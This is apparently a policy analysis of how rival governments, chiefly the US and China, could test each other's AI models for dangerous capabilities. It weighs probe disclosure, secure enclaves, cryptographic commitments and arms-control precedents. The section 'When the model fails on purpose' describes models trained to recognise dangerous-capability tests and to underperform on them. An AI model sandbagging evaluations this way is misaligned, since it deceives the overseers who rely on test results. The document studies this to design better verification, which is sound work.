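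A proxy tells the verifier less than a direct probe does, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance a model is dangerous. A direct probe gives a high score to 95 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A proxy gives a high score to 80 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of harmless ones.

| Result | Chance the model is dangerous, direct probe | Chance the model is dangerous, proxy |
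|---|---|---|
| High score | 83% | 40% |
| Low score | 1% | 7% |

A low score on the proxy is fairly reassuring if the owner hasn't separated the proxy skill from the dangerous one. A high score is a reason to look further, but it is hardly enough for a government to accuse a rival.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way for an arms control inspector to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how it is built. Such a method is called *zero-knowledge* because the inspector learns only that a claim is true.

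The inspector sends a beam of neutrons through the object towards a panel of detectors. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on what is in the way, so the counts alone would form a picture of the warhead. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with a count that a real warhead would bring up to a fixed total. If the total is 5,000 and a real warhead would let 1,200 neutrons through to one detector, the host loads that detector with 3,800. A real warhead then brings every detector to about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank picture. The host's counts vary randomly in the same way as the neutron counts, so the inspector can't learn anything from the noise either.

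The host could cheat by loading a panel to suit a fake. To catch this, the inspector also tests a warhead that is almost certainly real, such as one taken from a deployed missile, and decides at random which panel goes behind which object. A panel prepared for the fake produces a visible pattern behind the real warhead. A cheating host has at most an even chance of guessing the inspector's choice, so its chance of getting through five rounds is at most 1 in 32. Glaser and Goldston later helped test the idea in a laboratory, using metal cubes in place of warheads.

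The design is attractive because the detectors need no electronics, so neither side has to trust the other's computers. But it doesn't carry over well to dangerous-capability tests. It protects the inspected state's secrets, whereas here the verifier is trying to protect its own. It also works by comparing an object with a genuine example, and there is no agreed example of a harmless model. It could in principle show that the model under test is the one in use, but comparing fingerprints of the weights does that more simply. An owner can also train a model to recognise a test and fail it on purpose, a problem that doesn't arise with warheads.

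### What the tested state would object to

To use an enclave, the tested state would have to load its most valuable model into a machine along with code it can't fully read and questions it can't read at all. It would also have to trust the chips. Trask and colleagues accept that the lowest layers of software are closed and that users must rely on the manufacturer for them, but argue that these layers are the same for every customer, so nobody can use them to target a particular victim. That argument is unlikely to satisfy Beijing, because the manufacturers are Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies.

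The agreed list of operations addresses much of the worry about hidden code, since code that can't send data out can't steal the weights. Hidden questions remain a risk because the responses leave the enclave, and in the Gemini test AVERI received them in full. A test with 200 responses of 500 words each would give the verifier 100,000 words, far too few to copy a model but more than enough to reveal a military secret the model learned in training. The two sides could agree to release only the score, but then the verifier could not tell whether the model had failed or refused.

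Bucknall and colleagues note that owners may want to watch evaluators work to make sure they stay within agreed limits and handle secrets carefully. But watching them could expose the test questions. One option they suggest is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect this to be politically difficult even for companies. Two governments would also have to find someone who has the expertise to judge weapons questions and whom both trust with the answers.

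The tested state could instead ask to inspect a random sample of the questions just before the test, much as the warhead inspector chooses panels at random. If 10 of 200 questions were attempts to extract secrets, inspecting 20 would expose at least one about two times in three. But an honest verifier would also have to reveal 20 of its questions before the test began.

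## Disclosing the probes after the test

A verifier does less damage if it shows the tested state the questions after the test rather than before, because the model has already answered them and the state can no longer prepare it. But the verifier can't safely reuse the questions, and the tested state still learns from them what the verifier knows and fears.

The testing state may still have to disclose some probes if it wants to confront the rival with the result. A public accusation without evidence is easy to deny. The rival may want to contest the result, for example by arguing that the answer key treats ordinary textbook chemistry as dangerous, and it can't argue that without seeing the key. Other countries will want to know that the test was fair before they join sanctions.

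If the test ran through the owner's interface, the tested state already has the questions in its logs, so handing them over reveals almost nothing new. The answer key, the scoring rules and anything shown to a third country would still be new disclosures.

### The disclosure dilemma

Governments often know that another state has broken a rule but keep quiet, because the evidence would show how they found out. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study this problem in nuclear intelligence in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, calls the gain from exposing a violator the "incrimination benefit" and the harm that follows when others change their behaviour the "adaptation cost". A dilemma exists only when both are substantial. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, for example, it alerted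 Serbian leaders and allowed them to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

An early draft of the book's theory chapter describes the same trade-off in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States gained support at home and abroad by publishing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. In March 1963, a CIA memo warned that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future", and a damage assessment concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

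A verifier could try to keep the benefit of disclosure and avoid the harm by publishing only an edited account, such as a statement that the model completed 14 of 20 tasks involving attacks on water systems. Carnegie and Carson argue that editing often fails because it removes the details others need to check the claim, and because the audience knows the accuser has a stake in the outcome. Showing everything to close allies doesn't solve the problem either, because they are seldom the ones who need persuading. On a nuclear question, the United States might trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

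### Bodies that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that receives a state's sensitive evidence in confidence, has its experts check it, and publishes only their conclusions. The organisation needs secure storage and a reputation for unbiased technical judgement.

Carnegie and Carson's main evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They use new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and analyze all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They find that better protection of intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Similarly, American officials argued for years with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia over classified evidence, but once the tribunal had procedures to protect such material, they supplied intelligence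 that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević.

The nuclear result is hard to interpret. Carnegie and Carson say the end of the Cold War made reform at the IAEA possible, but it could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence and less interested in building weapons. The tribunal is a single case, but it shows more directly that procedures can change what a government is willing to hand over.

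Secure storage may also be less useful for AI tests between great powers. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems. The members tolerated this because most other states could not get in. But an American verifier would mainly want to keep its probes from China, which is one of the states most able to break in.

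A vault also can't stop a state from choosing which evidence to deposit. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to incriminate rivals and protect friends. A verifier could submit tests showing dangerous skills in a rival's model and keep quiet about an ally's model with the same skills. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an earlier article by Carnegie and Carson, adds that publicity can weaken a rule by revealing how often states break it, which is another reason to be selective.

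Acton (2014) agrees in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and international inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms agreements. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm them. An AI verifier has no obvious equivalent of the IAEA with which to share its findings.

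### How quickly the secrets age

A verifier could also wait before disclosing its probes. Carnegie and Carson note that governments and firms may be comfortable revealing sensitive information once it is out of date. How fast each part of a probe goes out of date mostly has to be inferred.

A state's fears change as technology and governments change, so a ten-year-old list of its priorities may be of little use to a rival. Some fears last much longer, such as the fear of an attack on the power grid. Elicitation methods probably lose their value faster than the list does, because developers keep finding the same methods on their own.

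A software flaw loses most of its value once users install a fix, which may take years for industrial equipment. Even then, if the date of the probe shows that the verifier knew about the flaw two years before the fix, the rival can search its old records for signs that the verifier used the flaw to break in.

Weapons knowledge stays hazardous longest because the underlying physics and biology don't change. Six of the seven volumes in Iraq's 2002 nuclear declaration covered work done before 1991, but the IAEA still removed information about weapons technology before passing the declaration to the UN Security Council, according to its *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*. Such knowledge becomes less hazardous mainly when it gets out through another source, because disclosing the probe then adds less to what a weapon builder could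 already learn.

A simple model assumes that the cost of a disclosure, C, halves every h years, so the cost remaining after t years is C × 2^(−t/h). The half-lives in the table are guesses. Software flaws are left out because the cost of disclosing them falls suddenly when a fix arrives.

| Content | Assumed half-life | Cost left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
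| Elicitation methods | 1 year | 50% | 3% | Almost none |
| Threat priorities | 4 years | 84% | 42% | 3% |
| Weapons knowledge | 30 years | 98% | 89% | 63% |

A single release date for the whole test would therefore be a poor choice, because ten years is longer than necessary for a prompt that everyone now uses but much too short for a weapons procedure. The verifier could instead set a date for each kind of content and release software flaws once they are fixed. But if the verifier releases 70 of 100 probes on schedule and holds back 30, the rival can guess that those 30 contain weapons knowledge or flaws that still work.

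The evidence also becomes less useful over time, because companies replace their models often and few governments would act on proof that a five-year-old model was dangerous. Although this makes delayed release a bad way to support an accusation, it is still a reasonable way to build trust in a verifier. If a state discloses its old tests and outside experts find them fair, other countries have some reason to believe its latest result, provided they know the state didn't rewrite the old tests before disclosing them.

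### Committing first and opening later

A commitment can provide that assurance if it is both *hiding* and *binding*. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment as hiding if the fingerprint reveals nothing about the document, and as binding if nobody can feasibly produce a different document with the same fingerprint.

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, propose that the owner of a private benchmark commit to each item separately, so that an auditor can pick a few at random to open. A version for two rival states might work like this:

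1. The verifier puts each probe in its own file, with the question, answer key and scoring rule. It adds a long random number to each file, because otherwise the tested state could guess a short question and check the guess against the fingerprint.
2. It gives the tested state the fingerprints of all the files.
3. The test runs, and both sides keep a record of which fingerprint belongs to which response. If the questions are hidden in a secure enclave, the enclave has to make this record.
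4. After the test, a random draw selects some of the probes.
5. The verifier hands over those files. The tested state recalculates the fingerprints and checks that the model received the same questions.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the chance that such a draw finds at least one bad item. If the verifier commits to n probes, swaps k of them afterwards and has to open m, the chance is

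P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Suppose the verifier committed to 100 probes and then swapped 20 of them. If the tested state picks 10 at random, the chance that it misses every swap is (80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91), or about 10 per cent. It therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of catching the verifier while seeing only a tenth of the content.

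| Probes swapped out of 100 | Chance of catching a swap, 10 opened | Chance of catching a swap, 20 opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% |
| 20 | 90% | 99% |

The draw is unlikely to catch a verifier that swaps a single probe, but one swap can change the score by only one point. To push a model from well below the pass mark to well above it, a verifier would have to swap many probes and would probably get caught.

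The tested state should not choose freely which probes are disclosed. If it has the questions in its logs and can match them to the fingerprints, it could ask for the ten answers it most wants. Karamuk and colleagues leave the choice to a public randomness beacon, a network that issues a new random number every three seconds. Several independent servers record the commitment, and a number issued a few seconds later determines the sample. In a capability test, the two sides would have to agree on a number issued after the test ended, because a verifier that knew the sample beforehand could swap all the other probes without being caught.

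Karamuk and colleagues also warn that a cheating verifier could register several commitments, wait for the draws and publish only the most favourable one. In the example above, five attempts would raise its chance of escaping from about 10 per cent to 39 per cent (1 − 0.905⁵). They propose that the parties agree in advance on a name for the commitment, and that the servers accept only one commitment under that name. Two states could get the same protection if the tested state received the fingerprints directly and signed for them.

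### What the opened probes can prove

If all ten opened probes match their fingerprints, the tested state has good evidence that the verifier did not replace many of the probes. The matches don't show that the questions were fair, because the verifier could have committed to 100 misleading questions, or to an answer key that marks harmless answers as dangerous. Karamuk and colleagues say their guarantees cover only the committed set, so the guarantees can't show that it was the right set or that nothing was left out.

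The opened probes give the tested state specific evidence it can dispute. It can show the ten questions and answer keys to its own experts, and run the questions on its model to see whether the responses are similar. But ten questions are a poor check on the overall score. If the verifier reports that the model passed 60 of 100 probes, the pass rate in a random ten has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 29 percentage points.

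A verifier could in principle prove some facts about its probes without disclosing them. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests publishing the fingerprint of a private test set alongside cryptographic proofs of facts about its contents. Such proofs would work for facts that a computer can check, such as the number of questions on each subject. They cannot establish whether a chemistry question is a fair sign of danger, which requires expert judgement.

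A random draw can also pick the most dangerous probe in the test. If 5 of the 100 probes contain material that the verifier must never release, a draw of ten has a 42 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Under Karamuk and colleagues' rules, an item that the owner refuses to open fails the audit, so the verifier would have to release the dangerous material or abandon its case.

Allowing refusals would badly weaken the check. If the verifier could refuse to disclose two of the ten probes drawn, and had swapped 20 probes, it would use its refusals on swapped ones. The tested state could then catch the swap only if the draw included at least three swapped probes, which would lower the chance of detection from about 90 per cent to about 32.

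The verifier would do better to separate the five dangerous probes before committing. It could use them for its own planning but leave them out of the score it bases an accusation on. The draw would then cover only probes it was willing to open. If the accusation depended on the five dangerous probes, someone both states trusted would have to inspect them.

### The papers Iran could not copy

The IAEA faced a similar problem with documents from some of its member states. The documents appeared to describe Iranian work relevant to nuclear weapons, including high-explosives tests and missile-related activities, and the agency called this work the "alleged studies". Iran said they were forgeries.

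In June 2008, Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the IAEA board that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not permitted to give Iran copies (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, 2008). He said it would clearly help the investigation if the suppliers released papers that posed no proliferation risk, including some that purportedly linked the three groups of studies. In another statement to the board, he reported that Iran had again asked for originals, or at least copies, and he called on the suppliers to let the agency share the documents.

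A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) said the agency had shown Iran enough for it to give substantive answers, but that being unable to provide copies or originals was still making further progress difficult. An IAEA statement (2009) said the agency's reports to the board described all the outside information that it had checked and that the suppliers had allowed it to share with Iran. The need for the suppliers' permission therefore seems to have limited what both the board and Iran could read.

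It is hard to say how much full disclosure would have achieved. Iran had also refused the agency access to documents and people the agency wanted to see, so it might have rejected genuine originals too. But the restrictions gave Iran a respectable reason to reject the evidence. The agency had protected its suppliers' secrets as Carnegie and Carson recommend, but it still needed to show evidence to the accused state.

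Fingerprints could have shown that nobody altered the papers after a certain date, but not who wrote them, so they would not have settled the argument about forgery. A verifier of AI models has an easier task. The tested state knows that the verifier wrote the questions. It needs to know only whether its model can answer them, and it can check that for itself.

### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

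In November 2002, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The declaration reached New York on 8 December and ran to about 12,000 pages. It was meant to show the council whether Iraq had disarmed, but it also contained information that others could have used to build a weapon.

The council first planned to treat its members equally. UN News' *To prevent proliferation, UN experts to review Iraqi Declaration before sharing it* (2002) reports that on 6 December they agreed to let the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the UN inspectors responsible for Iraq's other weapons, screen the declaration before any government saw it. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, said no council member would want anything the others could not have.

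The plan lasted two days. Julia Preston (2002) reported in the *New York Times* that screening would have taken seven to ten days and that senior American officials did not want to wait. They persuaded the other four permanent members to insist on seeing the text at once. The council's president then announced that members "with the expertise to assess the risk of proliferation" could have it. UN officials said only the permanent members qualified, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. to get uncensored copy of Iraq declaration*.

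All five of those countries already had nuclear weapons, so they would have gained very little from the nuclear sections. The ten elected members included Syria, and Inter Press Service reports that American officials did not want details of weapons production to reach countries that might be pursuing weapons. Another reason, according to one official, was that the declaration could have shown potential suppliers what Iraq still needed.

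The IAEA removed three kinds of material from the nuclear part: information about weapons technology, accounts of Iraq's attempts to develop weapons or sensitive production equipment, and anything that would serve as a "shopping list" or a guide to suppliers. It said it had kept the cuts to a minimum. The elected members got their copies on 17 December, and Dawn reported the next day that the permanent members had had the uncensored text for over a week. RFE/RL (2002) describes a 3,000-page version of a 12,000-page document. Most of the missing pages were probably supporting material, since UN News' *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration ready* (2002) gives the length of the main part alone as about 3,000 pages.

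According to UNMOVIC's *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, some members had received the text only a day before Blix briefed the council on 19 December, and preparing the edited version had fully occupied UNMOVIC's analysts. Anyone planning to edit probes for release should allow for the analysts' time this takes, because the people who can recognise dangerous content are usually the ones who should be analysing the results.

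The council's members disagreed about what the declaration showed. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) reports that the American ambassador called its omissions another material breach of Iraq's obligations. Syria's ambassador attended the meeting but declined to take part, because the elected members had received only edited copies and so could not evaluate the full text. Syria was sympathetic to Iraq and might have found another reason to object, but its complaint about the edited copies was reasonable.

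Little in the full text seems likely to have changed their minds. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged in *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002) that Iraq had already given the UN most of the information in some form, and that the new material had so far not changed British assessments. Those assessments were badly wrong. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no militarily significant stocks of banned weapons. Because the permanent members had full access, no one could complain that they lacked evidence, but that access did not prevent them from misjudging it.

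### Who should see what

A verifier has broadly the same disclosure options as the council. It can release everything, give everyone the same edited version or random sample, or give different audiences different amounts.

| Release | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Probes built from public material, or flaws that users have fixed | Nobody can take anything back |
| Partial | Showing that the verifier did not swap its probes | The missing parts invite suspicion |
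| Tiered | Audiences that differ in what they could misuse | Those who see less may reject the result |

The Security Council could sort its members by whether they were able to misuse what they read. A verifier must also consider whether a country should learn what the verifier fears, and the two concerns often conflict. A nuclear-armed rival would learn little about weapons from a nuclear probe but a good deal about the verifier's fears. A friendly country without nuclear weapons could safely learn about those fears but should not get the technical details. The verifier could show the rival a few complete probes from the random draw, and show friendly countries the full list of subjects and scores without the questions.

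Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, has proposed some sorting of this kind for friendly governments. She considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell an international network of similar bodies. She would share general testing standards by default and decide case by case whether to share detailed methods, including the tasks and elicitation techniques. She would keep the results of pre-release tests out of the network until the model is released, then decide case by case whether to share them. The institutes might still share some sensitive material with particular allies.

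A rival may also be able to combine what the verifier discloses to different audiences. A rival with ten complete probes could learn much more from them if it also obtained the list of subjects the verifier gave its friends. Before giving out either, the verifier should therefore assume that the rival will eventually see both and decide whether it could accept that.

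## When the evidence is worth the cost

A state has to decide whether to use a probe before deciding who may see it. Arms control negotiators have long faced a similar choice, because checking on a rival usually reveals more than either side would like.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a military advantage and decides to use it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and argues that it is the main obstacle to agreements to limit weapons.

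In the model, state B may secretly try to arm itself, and state A regularly makes B offers to keep the peace. Each attempt to arm takes k from B's payoff and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors. In each period the states have 1 unit of value to divide, and they value the next period at a fraction δ of the current one, so everything they will ever divide is worth 1/(1 − δ).

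A deal with inspections has to meet a *transparency requirement*, which removes B's reason to cheat in secret:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W_B − V_B) − k

S is how much more the two states together would get from the deal than if it broke down. W_B is what B could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and V_B is what B would get if A punished it for cheating. The right-hand side is B's gain from trying to arm. The left-hand side is the most B stands to lose by trying, and it grows as monitoring improves.

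The deal also has to meet a *security requirement*:

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW_B + (1 − λ)N_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W_A is what A could expect from starting a conflict while B is open to inspection, and N_B is what B could get without a deal, by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the sum on the left-hand side is larger than everything there is to divide, no offer will keep both states in the deal. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman replace W_A with the larger of W_A and what A would get without a deal, since A could also walk away.

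More intrusive inspections raise τ, which helps with the transparency requirement, but they also raise W_A. In an invented example where δ is 0.9, there are 10 units to divide. Suppose an attempt to arm uses up 0.1 units and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and B expects 6 units from a conflict once armed and 4 without a deal. The left-hand side of the security requirement is then 4.68 + 0.9W_A, so W_A can be at most about 5.9. If inspectors learned enough to raise A's prospects in a conflict to 7 units, no deal would be possible, however good the inspections were at catching cheats.

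The talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s show that countries can sometimes verify an agreement while exposing fewer secrets. Satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers, so verifying a ban required inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. In the second round of talks, the Americans asked for access to only one production site. They also designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987, although the Americans understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations.

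Coe and Vaynman present this case as a test of their theory, and it fits well. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power between the two rounds, wanted agreements with the West for many other reasons. Soviet leaders may have found the inspections less threatening partly because they already wanted the treaty.

### A probe leaks the other way

Coe and Vaynman focus on the danger that the inspector learns too much about the inspected state. But a probe also lets the inspected state, B, learn about the inspector, A. Their model excludes this by assuming that monitoring never improves B's prospects in a conflict. They reason that a state would already have disclosed any information it benefits from disclosing. That is reasonable for B's own secrets, but the probes can also reveal A's secrets to B.

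Dropping the assumption makes a deal harder to reach, though this is an inference from the model, not one of its published results. If the probes show B where A is weak, B does better in any later conflict. A's threat of punishment then worries B less, and B can demand more for staying in the deal, so both requirements become harder to meet. B can also protect itself by expelling the inspectors, but A can't take back a question that B has read. The ordinary leak still remains, since B has its AI's weights and training methods to protect.

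AI is also hard to inspect. Daley uses a comparison by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and fairly easy to tell apart from civilian structures. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Verification is hardest when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian use and the technology is so widespread that inspecting it closely exposes many other things.

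American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem in the late 1970s, when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets often asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this, and the talks failed.

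AI models are probably even harder to judge, because the same model can repair a hospital's software or attack it. A probe avoids part of this difficulty because it measures what the model can do, so nobody has to guess what the owner intends. But if every leading model can do the task, a high score doesn't show that the rival has broken any rule. The two states would have to agree on something narrower, such as not releasing a model that will help anyone carry out a certain kind of attack.

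### A break-even rule

A government deciding whether to expose a dangerous probe can compare it with the best harmless test it has. The rule below is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning applied to this case. Exposing the probe pays only if

added cost < p × (d_probe − d_harmless) × B

The added cost is the extra intelligence and hazard cost of using the dangerous probe instead of the harmless test. The chance that the rival has broken the rule is p, the two d's are the chances that each test would detect a violation, and B is the benefit of detecting one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a violation, the dangerous probe would detect it 70 per cent of the time and the harmless test 40 per cent, and detection is worth 60 units. The most the verifier should pay is

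0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) × 60 = 3.6 units

If the verifier compared the probe with no test, it would calculate a benefit of 0.2 × 0.7 × 60 = 8.4 units, and might accept a cost of 8 units for an improvement worth 3.6.

The rule assumes that both tests have the same false-alarm rate. If instead the harmless test wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliant models, the dangerous probe wrongly flags 5 per cent, and a false accusation does 20 units of harm, the probe is worth another 0.8 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.8 units.

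A verifier should usually run the harmless test first. With the same figures, that test would raise an alarm 16 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the verifier is willing to act on the alarm alone, it can keep the dangerous probe secret in those cases. It would expose the probe in only the other 84 per cent, so it could accept a loss of up to about 3.6 / 0.84 = 4.3 units each time. This assumes that the probe would catch every violation the harmless test catches and add no false alarms.

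The result is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If the chance of a violation is 5 per cent instead of 20, the break-even cost falls to 0.9 units, and at 50 per cent it rises to 9. The benefit of detection is even harder to estimate because it depends on what the government would do next. If acting on the evidence would prevent 200 units of harm, but the government has only a 30 per cent chance of acting, detection is worth 60 units. If the government knows it would not act, the benefit is zero and it should keep its probe in reserve.

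The rule can still settle clear cases. Exposing a question assembled from textbooks does almost no harm, so even a slightly better chance of detection justifies it. Exposing an unpatched software flaw may do far more harm than any plausible improvement in detection would justify, particularly if a flaw planted in purpose-built software would work nearly as well.

### When the model fails on purpose

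A model may perform badly on a dangerous probe even if it has the ability being tested, either because its owner trained it to or because it recognises the test. This makes the probe less likely to detect a violation. The harmless test may be less affected because it looks like ordinary work.

Continuing the example, the table shows how the largest loss a verifier should accept to expose the probe changes as deliberate failure becomes more common among states that break the rule.

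| Violators whose models hide the ability | Break-even cost if only the dangerous probe is affected | Break-even cost if both tests are affected equally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 units | 3.6 units |
| 20% | 1.9 units | 2.9 units |
| 40% | 0.2 units | 2.2 units |
| 60% | Not worth exposing | 1.4 units |

If hiding affects only the dangerous probe, the probe loses its advantage over the harmless test once about 43 per cent of violators hide the ability. Its chance of detecting a violation is then 0.7 × 0.57, or about 40 per cent, the same as for the harmless test.

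A dangerous probe is easier to recognise than a harmless task, so the middle column is probably closer to the truth. A rival that detects a probe can also train its next model to fail similar ones, which makes later tests less informative.

If a model does very well on harmless tasks but suspiciously badly on closely related dangerous ones, the verifier has some evidence of tampering. But the owner can say it removed the dangerous knowledge for safety, as a responsible company might. To tell tampering from a safety measure, the verifier would probably have to train the model a little on similar tasks and see whether the ability returns quickly. That requires much deeper access than sending the model questions, and the owner has strong reasons to refuse.

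### The case against exposing a dangerous probe

An opponent of these tests could argue that testing a rival's model exposes the probe, that exposure is very damaging, and that the result rarely changes what a government does. If all three claims are true, a verifier should never send a dangerous probe to a rival.

Whether a test exposes the probe depends on where it runs. A verifier that downloads an open-weight model can test it on its own computers without revealing anything. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 similarly limited large warships without inspections because, as Coe and Vaynman explain, spies and newspapers could easily tell whether a country was building a battleship. Secure enclaves may eventually keep test questions secret on a rival's premises, and the Gemini pilot suggests that they already can between parties that mostly trust each other. But a verifier would most want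 to test an unpublished model on a hostile state's servers, and opponents are right that the probe will probably leak there.

Some test items do much more harm than others if they are exposed. An item about a danger the verifier has already described in public reveals little about what it fears. An item that does not add to the rival's ability to cause harm creates little hazard unless it reaches somebody else. Most of the harm probably comes from a few items, such as those that reveal unpatched flaws, unpublished weapons procedures or the best methods for drawing out a model's capabilities. A verifier can leave these out and still run a useful, though weaker, test.

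Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give opponents some support. They compare four areas in which rivals could cooperate on AI safety and judge cooperation harder on evaluations than on research into verification mechanisms, which are ways to check claims about AI systems. Verification can often confirm something both sides already know, such as how much computing power a training run used, while an evaluation may reveal something new about the model and may require knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. Joint tests may also give each side privileged access to the other's testing systems, which it could then sabotage.

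The paper does not advise against cooperating on evaluations, and notes that tests for false or biased content need not involve national security secrets. It deliberately leaves out the benefits of cooperating in each area. Its ranking is therefore a good guide to which tests are likely to be riskiest, but it doesn't show whether a risky test is worth running.

The objection that results rarely change policy is harder to answer. Few governments would impose sanctions on a major power because of a test score, and the Security Council's permanent members read Iraq's full weapons declaration in 2002 and still misjudged it. But a test can be useful without finding a violation. When a deal works in Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitored state never tries to arm because it expects to get caught, so the monitoring is worthwhile even though it finds nothing.

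The break-even rule leaves out this deterrent effect because it treats the chance of a violation as fixed. Suppose that chance is 20%, and a violation does 100 units of harm if undetected and 40 if detected. With the harmless test, which detects 40% of violations, the expected harm is 0.2 × (100 − 0.4 × 60), or 15.2 units. The dangerous probe detects 70%. If the rival's fear of the probe also halves the chance of a violation, the expected harm is 0.1 × (100 − 0.7 × 60), or 5.8 units. Using the probe instead of the harmless test then reduces expected harm by 9.4 units, compared with 3.6 if the chance of a violation stays at 20%.

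A secret test does not deter a rival, and an open test does so only if the rival expects consequences when its model fails. The United States and China have no agreement on dangerous capabilities, so neither would be breaking one if its model failed. Until they have one, the objection is mostly right about secret tests, which are useful mainly for the verifier's own defences.

### The case for exposing it

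The most common argument for cooperation between the United States and China is that they face the same dangers. Lim and Kok report that experts see room for the two rivals to work together on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks on AI and national security, discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. If a Chinese model would help a terrorist make a virus, citizens of both countries would be in danger, and both governments should want to know.

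This is a good reason to tell a rival about a dangerous result, but a weaker reason to send it a dangerous probe, because China can test its own models. An American probe adds most when it draws on something American experts know and Chinese experts don't, but such probes are also the most damaging to expose. The danger also has to be one that both governments want to prevent. Both would like to stop criminals from making viruses, but Beijing might see a model that could shut down the American power grid as a useful weapon.

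In 2023, AI safety researchers debated how much to publish about the abilities of language models that can act on their own. Supporters of openness said that sharing test tasks and results would lead companies and governments to take precautions sooner. One rough guess was that these benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI development. That guess left out the harm from informing a hostile state, so it can't justify sharing a secret test. It does support sharing results, and a government can often announce that a model is dangerous without publishing the test questions.

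Exposing probes to a rival could be easier to accept if each state tested the other's models. Each would then see the other's probes, and what it learned would offset some of the intelligence it gave away. The state with the better experts would still lose more than it gained, and exchanging hazardous content increases the risk that it leaks to a third party.

Mutual testing also has to survive the temptation to cheat. Suppose that testing the other side's model is worth b to a state in each round, and submitting its own real model for testing costs it c. A state could submit a weakened model instead and avoid that cost until the other side noticed and ended the arrangement. If it expects to get caught after one round, and an honest arrangement has a probability r of continuing to the next round, honesty pays when

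c ≤ r × b

With a 70 per cent chance of another round and a benefit of 10 units, each state could tolerate a loss of up to 7 units. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the other side notices, because a convincingly weakened model might go undetected for years.

A verifier may also learn a lot about its rival during the test. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former senior US officials make a similar case for talks. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going". She asked whether Americans wanted to give up the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

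Chu was talking about dialogue, but tests should reveal more, since a model's responses are harder to shape than an official's remarks. Her argument is fair from Washington's point of view, but it would also give a Chinese official a strong reason to refuse, because the security requirement is not met when the inspecting state expects to exploit what it learns.

Refusing inspection can be dangerous too. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s mainly because he feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. He had reason to, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. A state's refusal to let a rival test its most advanced model would likewise be weak evidence that the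 model was dangerous.

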